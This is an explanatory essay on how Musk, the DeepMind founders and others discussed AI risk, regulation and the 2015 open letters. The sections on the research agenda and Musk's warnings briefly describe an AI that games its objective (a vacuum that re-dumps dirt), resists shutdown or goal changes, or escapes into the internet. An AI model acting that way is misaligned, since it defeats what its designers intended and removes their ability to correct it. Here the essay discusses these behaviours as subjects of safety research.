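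If the spokesperson was right, Musk was not writing for an audience, so the comment is better evidence of what he believed than his stage remarks. He said much the same at a private dinner on 19 November 2014. The New York Times (2018) reported that Zuckerberg invited Musk to his home in Palo Alto, where two researchers from Facebook's AI lab and two other executives joined them and tried to change Musk's mind. Yann LeCun, who led the lab, remembered Musk telling the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

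### His remarks in 2015

Musk was calmer on stage in March 2015. At a conference in San Jose, Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, reminded him that he had compared AI with nuclear weapons, and Musk stressed that he had said "potentially", according to Just Auto. He was there to talk about self-driving cars, which Tesla was developing. "I don't think we have to worry about autonomous cars", he said, according to a transcript published by Gizmodo, because they are a narrow form of AI.

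The distinction is reasonable, since a program that can only drive cannot take over anything else. It also suited Musk, because it exempted his own company's AI from his warning.

Stanford eCorner's *Elon Musk’s Vision for the Future [Entire Talk]* (2015) records Musk's conversation with Steve Jurvetson, a SpaceX investor, on 7 October 2015. Musk recalled that as a student he had listed five things likely to affect humanity's future. He thought the internet, sustainable energy and life on other planets would almost certainly be good, but genetics and AI were "a little more dodgy". He called them a double-edged sword, where "you're not sure which edge is the worst".

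Musk also told Jurvetson that AI seemed to be accelerating, and that one way to check was to see whether your forecasts for a technology kept moving closer. He applied this test to self-driving cars, which he had thought were ten years away in 2012, five years away in 2013, and three years away or less in 2015. His expected arrival date therefore moved from 2022 to 2018, and then to 2018 or slightly earlier. The final drop from five years to three could simply reflect the two years that had passed, so by his own test the evidence for continuing acceleration was weak. By the end of 2018, there was still no car that could drive itself everywhere.

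### The $10 million gift

Musk attended the Future of Life Institute's conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. On 15 January the institute announced his $10 million gift. Musk said he gave the money because leading AI researchers were saying that AI safety is important and "I agree with them" (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). The researchers had said so in the institute's January open letter, which Musk also signed.

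Most of the money was for technical research and the rest for work in economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015). Galef (2015) announced in *January 2015 Newsletter* that applications opened on 22 January. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported in March that about 300 teams had asked for a total of around $100 million. Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to send full proposals by 17 May. A panel met in late June to make the final choice, and on 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, about one in eight of the applicants.

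The winners were to share about $7 million over up to three years, with an average award of about $194,000. Musk provided up to $6 million of the total, and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, provided $1,186,000, explaining its decision in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the institute set aside $1.5 million for the largest project, a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy, and awarded $136,000 to a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control".

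Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, lists some of the others. Three teams were working on ways for machines to learn what people want by watching them. Benja Fallenstein, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied how to keep a superintelligent system's interests aligned with human values. Manuela Veloso, at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich, the president of the main association of AI researchers, wanted them to detect when they could not handle a new situation. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend Musk's remaining $4 million later on whichever areas looked most promising.

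Open Philanthropy was pleased with the results but openly described the problems. Musk's gift had to pay out $2 million in each of three years, which made it hard to fund short projects. If one-year projects had taken half of the first year's money, $1 million would have gone unspent in each of the next two years. Reviewers had also advised finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong teams withdrew, and Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets might be one reason why few of the winners worked on deep learning. In hindsight this was a serious gap, because today's frontier models are based on deep learning. Dario Amodei, whom Altman had thanked for his help with *Machine intelligence, part 2*, helped Open Philanthropy review the applications.

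These were the first grants aimed at mainstream academic research on AI safety, according to Open Philanthropy, so even a few million dollars mattered. But they did little to bring about the oversight Musk had mentioned at MIT. Although some of the money paid for policy research, none of the projects the institute highlighted was a campaign for a law. Open Philanthropy worried that attention to the field might lead to counterproductive regulation, but it expected the grants to make this less likely.

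### What AI researchers objected to

Some critics questioned Musk's credentials. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), the writer Ramez Naam pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and collected the views of people who were. One of them, Michael Littman of Brown University, called predictions of "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic, according to Polhemus (2015), *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*. Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said the subject rarely came up, according to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*.

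In May 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander replied with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list on Slate Star Codex of researchers who took the risk seriously. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) explained that Alexander included only the most prestigious, such as professors with many highly cited papers and respected scientists at large companies. His list refuted the claim that no real expert was worried, but it could not show that most were. The Week reported that most full-time AI researchers considered the fears premature.

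Naam also quoted an objection to the argument itself from Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had written that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". A program can indeed be very good at answering questions without ever acting on its own, but that is reassuring only as long as developers keep intelligence and autonomy separate. AI companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

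Lanier objected that the fear of AI drew attention away from the devices that do the damage. He imagined cheap, 3D-printed drones killing people, and argued that society would have to stop them whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm controlled them. This is more practical advice for a regulator than anything Musk offered. It works well for weapons, but less well for a program that does its harm through ordinary computers and networks, which nobody can ban.

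MIRI replied to Lanier and the other Edge contributors in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014). It complained that several of them misunderstood the standard case for AI risk and had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book. Musk was partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because he had brought up *Terminator* himself. By July 2015 Max Tegmark, the president of the institute that was spending Musk's money, was telling reporters that the *Terminator* scenario was dangerous mainly because it distracted people from the real issues.

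Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was an objection about timing. He told Splinter that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and that he did not know how to work on something so distant. He was more worried about machines displacing workers quickly. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader replied that Ng had chosen a problem on which early work would obviously be absurd, when the dispute was over whether the same was true of AI. LeCun's position was closer to Musk's than the dinner suggests. Another reader summarized LeCun as agreeing that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near, but thinking that it was not near and that people should talk about the risk without acting on it yet.

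### Whose claims about pace have held up

Ng's main evidence was the poor quality of machine translation between English and Chinese, but AI models now translate well enough to compete with professionals. He also said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Designs have changed a great deal since then, but the systems that now translate well are still neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text. He was right that people learn a language from far less text.

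His estimate of hundreds or thousands of years also looks much too long. The same models that translate can write software and prove new theorems, and working on their safety is now an ordinary job at AI companies. In 2023 Altman and Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive, were among those who signed a statement describing extinction from AI as a risk on the scale of nuclear war. Ibrahim told Fortune (2026) that the probability was "not zero" and that any more precise figure would be a guess.

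Lanier had cited full conversation with a machine as something AI researchers kept promising too early, but chatbots can now do it. His more general warning has held up better. He wrote that knowing you are accelerating does not tell you when you will arrive if you don't know how far away the goal is. This was a good reply to Musk, who kept predicting when AI would reach a given point from how fast it was improving.

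Musk was more accurate than Ng about the direction and speed of AI progress, but the ten-year outer limit he gave in his Edge comment passed in November 2024 without an AI disaster on the scale of his warnings. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter of 1 August 2026 listed a "loss-of-control incident at OpenAI", which Musk had co-founded. That is the kind of event he had in mind when he wrote about systems escaping into the internet, but it came more than a year and a half after his outer limit.

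## What did Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman say about AI risk and ethics?

Musk pointed to DeepMind as a reason for alarm, but its founders were much calmer in public. In 2014 and 2015 they said safety and ethics were important, that human-level AI was a long way off, and that Google was setting up an ethics board. Hassabis thought it was too early to regulate AI, and Suleyman called existential risk a distraction. But in 2011, about three years before Google bought DeepMind, Legg had named AI as his number one risk for the century.

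### Legg's doctoral thesis

Legg finished his doctorate at the University of Lugano in June 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning machine devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, treats the simpler ones as more likely, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need infinite computing power, but Legg could use it to reason about extremely intelligent machines before any existed.

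He also used the theory to define machine intelligence. His measure adds up how well an agent does across all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V is the reward the agent can expect to earn there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, so one with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. An agent gets a high score by achieving many different goals in many different situations, and the score doesn't depend on whether those goals are good for people. Bostrom later separated intelligence from goals in the same way. Legg thought that a superintelligent machine would have close to absolute power because it could achieve so much.

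In the last chapter of his thesis, Legg argued that people might build a superintelligent machine. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a computer can fill a building, and signals travel about 4 million times faster in a microchip than along a nerve fibre. He put the brain's capacity at roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, based on 10¹⁴ synapses and neurons that can fire about 100 times a second. Altman's footnote seven years later assumed an average of 5 firings a second, which gives a figure 20 times smaller. Legg admitted that nobody knew how much computing power this would take. He thought a fast enough computer was about ten years away if his estimate was 100 times too low.

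He argued that even a small chance of success justified preparation, because the result could be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He didn't predict that anyone would succeed. But he wrote that ethical thinking tends to lag behind technology, and that if people waited until intelligent machines seemed very likely, it would be too late to think the issues through.

Legg wrote little in his thesis about how the nightmare would come about. He called its final section "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?" but never quite answered the question. He later ended a talk with almost the same question while he was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, according to an outline on the events site Upcoming.

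Researchers had little to gain from raising the subject in 2008. Legg described superintelligence as almost taboo among them because they thought it belonged in science fiction. But he had friends in the small group that took it seriously. He praised the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and won a $10,000 prize named after it.

### Legg's answers in 2011

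In 2011 Legg answered written questions from Alexander Kruel, who was asking AI experts about the technology's risks and posting their replies on LessWrong. Kruel asked by what year human-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, assuming no war or disaster prevented it. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. His first two dates were earlier than the medians of 2022 and 2040 in the expert survey that Müller and Bostrom ran soon afterwards.

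At the end of that year Legg also described his forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mode (the most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028. A log-normal curve rises quickly to its peak and falls slowly, which allows for long delays. The dates he gave Kruel have roughly this shape. They are 7, 17 and 39 years after 2011, and each wait is a little over twice the one before.

However, the mode and mean imply a narrower spread. They fall 13 and 16 years after the end of 2011. In a log-normal distribution, the mean divided by the mode equals e^(1.5σ²), where σ sets the width of the curve, so σ is about 0.37. That puts the 90 per cent date at about 2036, not 2050. Legg was much less consistent about how long AI might take if progress was slow than about the middle of his forecast.

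He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came close to this description in 2022, about three years later than he expected.

Kruel asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg said he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He counted only extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI, and he doubted anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so "pretty efficiently". He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Altman compared the same two dangers in 2015 and also put AI first.

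Journalists found the interview when Google bought DeepMind. The Center for Journalism Ethics, in *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, noted that Bianca Bosker of The Huffington Post saw Legg's outlook as a possible motive for the ethics board. Business Insider's *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears* (2014) quoted his remark that human extinction "will probably occur" eventually, and took it to mean that DeepMind's own work might cause it. But Legg had distinguished extinction soon after human-level AI from extinction at any time in the next million years, and this remark was about the long run. Business Insider left out his far more alarming estimate of a 5 to 50 per cent chance of extinction soon after human-level AI.

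Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build it. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so he expected abstract analysis of its safety to be shaky. This gave him a reason to build AI while fearing it. His answer is incomplete, because researchers can compare possible designs and rule out dangerous ones before building anything. But the history of deep learning mostly supports his view, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on working models.

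Legg wanted much more money for work on AI risk but thought the main obstacle was cultural. He expected serious study of the problem to stay on the fringe until more people believed human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes. He also saw a danger in greater awareness, because large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race by the time mainstream researchers began to worry.

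He also said he would think human-level AI was getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and carry its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's Atari system later came close to the first ability but not the second, because it learned each of its 49 games from scratch.

Legg wrote the thesis before he had any commercial stake in AI. His stake was still small when he gave the interview in 2011, about a year after DeepMind was founded. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine investigation by 1843, reports that the company raised £2 million in early funding, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in 2014.

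Thiel was also the Singularity Institute's biggest donor, so talk of AI risk might have appealed to him. But he had said in 2009 that his greatest fear was that the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence starts advancing rapidly, would take too long to arrive, so an entrepreneur trying to please him would have done better to promise fast progress.

### The founders' joint essay

In a 2015 essay for Edge, Hassabis and colleagues said they had spent years "standing up for the idea" that AI safety and ethics deserved serious thought. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer known for his work on Skype, gave independent support for this when he spoke at the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference that January. Tallinn had approached Hassabis at another conference in early 2011, and later invested in DeepMind and joined its board. He invested in AI companies so that he could "hang around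 in their kitchen" and talk to people about safety. He said that these concerns "did indeed resonate" with the DeepMind team and that the company had been instrumental in organising the Puerto Rico conference.

Tallinn was praising a company he had invested in, but he also described his unease. Over lunch, Hassabis showed him a video of the Atari program's tunnel trick in Breakout. Tallinn was delighted as a technologist, but he also thought he might be watching a toy version of how an AI disaster would begin, with a machine suddenly showing an ability nobody expected.

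The Edge essay has none of this unease. The founders compared AI to "any powerful technology" whose benefits depend on careful use. They attributed the "doomsday images" in the media partly to Hollywood and wrote that "the reality is not so extreme". They did not mention extinction, superintelligence or law. They referred to "many subtle safety and ethical questions" but did not say what these were, so the phrase could refer to anything from medical privacy to human extinction.

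In his thesis, Legg had urged people to start work at once despite the long wait for AI, because the questions were hard and good answers would take a long time. The essay presented the same wait as reassuring because it would give researchers time to prepare. The two positions are logically compatible, but the essay was much less likely to make anyone hurry.

The essay's forecast is also more confident than the one Legg had given Kruel. The founders mentioned predictions that human-level AI might be just around the corner and replied, "It's not." In 2011, Legg had given it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018, three years after the essay. He could have changed his mind since then, or he might have thought a 10 per cent chance was too small to mention. "A generation of talented researchers" suggests 20 or 30 years, which would put human-level AI between 2035 and 2045, later than Legg's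 middle estimate of 2028. The essay may also have been a compromise among the three people who signed it.

### Suleyman calls existential risk a distraction

Suleyman was blunter in June 2015 at AI2015, a Bloomberg conference. According to Business Insider's *Google*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report of the talk, he said that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and had completely overshadowed the debate. He described AI as a powerful tool that people control and "whose capabilities we limit", as they do with washing machines and tractors. He also spent several minutes showing slides of impending natural disasters, which he considered a more urgent worry.

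Without dismissing safety, Suleyman objected to letting one remote danger displace all other concerns. Many AI researchers agreed, and Lanier had made a similar complaint the year before. But the washing machine is a poor comparison, because its designers choose every step of the wash, whereas DeepMind's Atari player found methods its programmers had not thought of. DeepMind was also trying to make its systems as general and capable as possible, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to limit their capabilities.

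### Why Legg and Suleyman sounded so different

Legg thought AI was the greatest risk of the century. Four years later, his co-founder Suleyman told a conference that this kind of talk was getting in the way. They may well have disagreed. Legg came to AI through mathematics and spent years on theories of superintelligence. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman dropped out of Oxford at 19 to help set up a telephone counselling service, then worked on policy for the Mayor of London. So it is not surprising that he cared more about problems people already had.

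Suleyman kept this opinion after leaving Google. In September 2023 he called the existential threat a "completely bonkers distraction" and said there were about 101 more practical issues to discuss, as Confino (2023) reported in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*. He no longer had a reason to repeat Google's views, but he was running another AI company and still had a commercial reason to reassure people. His view later shifted. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg (2025) that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us" until it could prove the system would stay safe.

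Their audiences also differed. Kruel asked Legg directly about extinction, on a website whose readers already took the idea seriously. Suleyman, whose job was to put DeepMind's AI into Google's existing services, spoke at a business conference and stressed that DeepMind's work would improve those services. The setting can explain his soothing tone but not why he called the whole subject a distraction, since Hassabis told general audiences that year that the concerns were valid.

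The founders also seem to have followed a company line. Suleyman joked to his audience that people used to complain about AI's failure and now complained about its success. The founders had already used that joke in their Edge essay, crediting it to Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. When someone tried to ask Legg after the sale whether his opinion of the risks had changed since 2011, the reply was that DeepMind was not doing any media.

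Suleyman's words seem to reflect a real disagreement, because he was still saying the same thing eight years later. Legg probably stopped giving public estimates of extinction risk to follow a company line. He may also have wanted a calm debate himself, if he still feared that companies and governments would panic and start an arms race.

### Hassabis on danger and regulation

Hassabis took a position between his two colleagues. In a December 2014 MIT Technology Review profile, he laughed that DeepMind was "still playing Atari games currently" but added, "we are on the first rungs of the ladder." 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* quotes the passage, in which the magazine took his plans for an ethics board as a strong sign that he expected swift progress. That inference was at odds with the Edge essay, which he signed at about the same time,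 and a board can also be a sensible precaution against something distant.

Hassabis explained his views more fully to the BBC in September 2015. Ahmed, in *Google's Demis Hassabis*, reported that he thought there were "valid concerns" about AI and that people should debate them now, decades before the technology was powerful enough to worry about. He called *Terminator* extremely unrealistic. He worried more about "unintended things - something you might have missed" than about people deliberately building AI to control weapons. This is close to Altman and Bostrom's argument about machines that pursue badly chosen goals, but Hassabis didn't say how bad the result might be.

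He then said it was "much too early to think about regulation", because nobody yet knew the right things to regulate. In embryology, he said, there is "physical stuff", and people can decide whether they want it, whereas a machine's goals and values are much harder to define. He expected researchers to learn more about both over the next decade, and thought their findings would suggest what to put in a regulatory framework.

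This is a good argument against detailed rules. Altman's own list shows the problem, since he wanted the first superhuman machine to avoid harming humanity but admitted that nobody knew how to ensure this. But the argument doesn't apply to his more practical proposals, that governments find out who is training powerful systems and ask for demonstrations. Hassabis said there was already a lot of "dialogue" with official bodies, including the British government, but a company can withdraw from such talks at any time.

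His argument also depended heavily on when human-level AI would arrive. After a decade of research, the first rules would come in around 2025. If human-level AI was many decades away, as he told an audience that November, governments would have plenty of time to improve them. If Legg's middle estimate of 2028 was right, they would have about three years. In June 2026, Hassabis did call for "smart regulation" that is "fleet-footed" enough to keep up with the technology, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

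None of the three founders called for legislation in these essays, talks and interviews, so Altman went well beyond them on this point. Google had an interest in avoiding new laws, but many people who worried about AI risk were also wary of politics. Tallinn, who had no doubt about the danger, told the Puerto Rico conference that politics was "a very blunt instrument" whose side effects usually outweighed its intended ones. He wanted people to build consensus first and to promote only policies whose side effects they could expect to be good.

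Hassabis gave his other long public talk of the year at the British Museum on 4 November 2015. The Royal Television Society (RTS) and the Institution of Engineering and Technology organised it, and many of the listeners worked in television. Bell (2015), in *Will smart machines out-create us?*, reported that one listener asked about Stephen Hawking's fear of AI. Hassabis said he had had a long chat with Hawking, who seemed "quite reassured" afterwards, though this is only Hassabis's side of the conversation. He told the audience that current problems were "much more prosaic" and that it was easy to get carried away with science fiction.

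Someone else asked whether DeepMind's published code might fall into the wrong hands. Hassabis said the company published almost everything because sharing knowledge helps humanity advance. He acknowledged that this might not always be right for its later work, and said DeepMind would have to decide case by case.

### What they announced about the ethics board and military work

The ethics board was the most concrete safety measure the founders got from the sale. DeepMind had insisted on it, which was some evidence that they meant what they said about safety. Yet they told the public very little about it. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (February 2014), Lin and Selinger asked whether the board was a basic precaution or a desperate attempt to save humanity from extinction, and complained that gossip was filling an "information-vacuum". The founders' later remarks did not supply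 the missing information. An extract from MIT Technology Review's *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that the members' names were still secret that year.

| Date | What the founders said about the board | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Hassabis is setting it up inside Google to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI. | 9to5Google |
| June 2015 | Suleyman will not name the members but promises, "We will make it public in due course." | Business Insider |
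| September 2015 | Hassabis says Google is setting up a committee to look at the company's work. | Ahmed |
| November 2015 | Hassabis says DeepMind joined Google partly because senior people there liked the idea of an ethics committee. | Bell |
| Early 2016 | Hassabis says Google will probably disclose the names "shortly". | *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* |

These statements leave it unclear whether the board existed by the end of 2015. Suleyman's refusal to name its members in June implied that it had some, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had created it. Three months later, Hassabis talked as though Google was still setting it up. The two RTS reports of his November talk do not resolve this. Bell's inserts "our" before "ethics committee", which would mean that DeepMind already had one before the sale, while the other inserts "having an", which would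 mean only that Google liked the idea.

It was also unclear whether the board was meant to supervise DeepMind or to educate people. The Wall Street Journal understood that it would keep DeepMind's work safe and legal. But in 2016, Hassabis said DeepMind was "nowhere near anything we would be worried about" and that the board was "more about getting everyone up to speed". He also wanted a similar external board that several companies would share.

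Without the members' names, nobody outside could tell whether they were experts or whether they all worked for Google, though there can be good reasons to keep names private, such as protecting members from lobbying while they learn the subject. The founders also did not say whether the board could stop a project. That matters more than who sat on it, because a board without that power could only give advice.

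Hassabis mentioned the commitment on military work in passing at the British Museum, after an audience member accused him of having "taken the Yankee dollar" by selling to Google. He defended the sale by mentioning the ethics committee, then added, "We had already ruled out obvious things such as military or intelligence applications."

This was more definite than anything he said about the board, because he named two uses that DeepMind would not allow. "Already" suggests that DeepMind made the decision before or during the sale, but Hassabis did not say whether it was in the contract, how long it would last or who could change it. He also did not say that it applied to the rest of Google, which had bought seven robotics firms in December 2013. Lin and Selinger pointed out that one of them, Boston Dynamics, held contracts with the American military. If the exclusion covered only DeepMind's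 own projects, another part of Google could have used DeepMind's published methods for military work without breaking it.

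## Which future founders signed the 2015 open letters, and what did the letters ask for?

Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Musk signed the January letter, as did Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year. They asked for research on keeping AI beneficial, but not for any law. Hassabis and Musk also signed the July letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Altman is not among the prominent signatories of either letter.

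### The Puerto Rico conference

The January letter grew out of a private conference that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a DeepMind investor, helped pay for the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman among the eleven members of the scientific organising committee, which supports Tallinn's remark that DeepMind had been instrumental in organising the conference.

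About 70 researchers came to the meeting. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that the organisers had been planning it for at least six months, so they began well before Musk's "demon" remark made AI risk a popular news story. They invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. The institute later posted slides from most speakers, but none from Hassabis or Musk.

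Hassabis spoke in a session on how and when people might create human-level AI. Musk and Nick Bostrom spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", about whether AI might improve itself so fast that it far surpassed humans. Legg was on the panel that followed.

Speakers spent the last morning on law, discussing how to improve legislation "to best protect the AI industry and consumers" and who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone. Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, was on the panel. The attendees who later signed the letter nevertheless left legislation out of their recommendations.

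### What the January letter recommended

The signatories wrote that AI research was progressing steadily and that even small improvements had become worth large sums, which attracted more investment. They called an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". Because AI had so much potential, they wanted more research on making it robust and beneficial, and they summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The full text, a few paragraphs long, is in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

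The signatories mentioned "potential pitfalls" without naming any. The words "risk", "danger" and "extinction" do not appear in the letter. The signatories did not ask for a law, a pause or a limit on what anyone could build. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* pointed out that they were not calling for a ban on AI research. An AI company could have followed the letter's advice by hiring a few safety researchers and otherwise carrying on as before.

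### The research agenda

The signatories attached a much longer list of research questions. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published a version of it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* and thanked Hassabis, among others, for feedback. Stuart Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

Their short-term questions covered jobs, inequality, privacy and legal liability, as well as four technical problems:

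- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its requirements doesn't also do something unwanted.
- **Security:** stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** letting people correct the system after it has started running.

A proof that a system is safe has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Even if the proof is flawless, the system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong thing to ask for. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Its designers should have asked for a clean floor. Altman described the same problem a few weeks later, when he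 wrote that programs satisfy their fitness functions in ways nobody predicted.

The long-term questions overlapped with Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running. The agenda recommended work on designing systems that don't resist shutdown or changes to their goals, which researchers call "corrigible." It also covered self-improving software, where verification faces a mathematical limit. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system that is sufficiently powerful can prove its own consistency. A program therefore can't use the obvious method to prove that a successor that reasons the same way is trustworthy.

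Russell and colleagues argued that a "nonnegligible" chance of building such machines was enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down. They did not claim that such machines were likely. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and research could lower its probability by one in 10,000, the research would be worth up to $100 million. But unlike home insurance, which pays out even if the owner knows nothing about fire, safety research is worth funding only if it works. Andrew Ng doubted that it would, because he thought nobody knew how to do anything useful so early.

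"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" raised legal questions without taking a position on them. It mentioned a proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission in the United States and suggested criteria for judging policies, such as whether anyone could enforce them. It also asked whether a ban on autonomous weapons was practical, and whether "autonomy" could be defined precisely enough to write one.

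### Why optimists and pessimists both signed

Bostrom signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who had warned about superintelligence for years. But the signatories also included Yann LeCun, who had tried at a dinner two months earlier to talk Musk out of his fears, and Oren Etzioni, who had published a rebuttal of the dystopian view. They could all agree that AI systems should do what people want.

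The letter's supporters disagreed about its purpose. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who helped to organise the conference, told Popular Science that it was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer-term problems. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". The magazine accused other journalists of lying when they presented the letter as a plea to save humanity from machines. Musk then announced his $10 million gift and talked about scenarios in which civilisation does not recover. The magazine added an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

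A signature on the January letter is therefore good evidence of support for safety research, but it doesn't reliably indicate how worried the signer was. The letter was about as mild as the DeepMind founders' essay for Edge, and far milder than Legg's 2011 answers about extinction. It gives no sign that Legg and Suleyman disagreed about existential risk.

The letter's mildness was probably useful, though. Legg had thought the main obstacle to work on AI risk was cultural, and the letter made the subject more respectable because its signers included the president of the main association of AI researchers and the research directors of Google and Microsoft. Some of them would not have signed a demand for regulation.

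### Dates, numbers and missing names

The letter became public on 11 January 2015, when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatories, including Musk and all three DeepMind founders. Galef (2015) announced it for the institute the same day in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The institute's page for the letter now incorrectly dates it to 28 October 2015, which probably reflects a later version of the website.

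The number of signatures had grown to nearly 7,000 when AI Magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its winter issue. The institute's counter later reached 11,251. The journal's online record lists Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman as authors because it credits the first ten people to sign, so the listing is not evidence that they wrote the text.

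Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of Vicarious, signed immediately after the three from DeepMind. Musk also signed the letter, and DeepMind and Vicarious were the two AI start-ups he had invested in.

AI Magazine printed the names of about 110 early signatories. Altman, Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI, are not among them. They are also missing from the Future of Life Institute's selection of prominent signatories. But the 110 names are about 1 per cent of the final total, and any of the three could have signed later. Many of the early signatories had just been in Puerto Rico. The institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) does not list any of the three among the participants, so they may not have been there when the letter circulated.

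Disagreement is an unlikely explanation for at least two of them, given their other conduct. Altman asked for much more than the letter did in essays he published a few weeks later. Amodei helped choose which research projects received grants under the programme that followed the letter.

The names that do appear are fairly reliable. The Future of Life Institute (2016) explains that it checks every signature by email, filters out duplicates and has someone review the list. For some signatories, it also contacts the person directly or finds a public declaration.

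### The July letter

The July letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), covered only autonomous weapons, and its signatories wanted governments to ban them. They defined these as weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description. They excluded cruise missiles and drones for which a human chooses every target.

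Most of the letter is about an arms race. The signatories expected such weapons to be feasible within years, not decades, and thought that if one major military power pushed ahead, others would almost inevitably follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons would not need rare and expensive materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. The signatories expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and eventually reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. They granted that replacing soldiers with machines would save lives on the side that owned the machines, but said it would also make starting a war easier.

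The signatories also had a professional interest, because they feared that AI weapons would cause a public backlash against the whole field. They pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

Altman had drawn the same contrast with nuclear weapons in *The Software Revolution* in February, but he concluded that nobody could outlaw the knowledge. Low cost does make an arms race more dangerous and a ban harder to police, but the chemical weapons treaty is a reasonable answer, because a ban can reduce the use of a weapon even if it can't stop everyone from making it.

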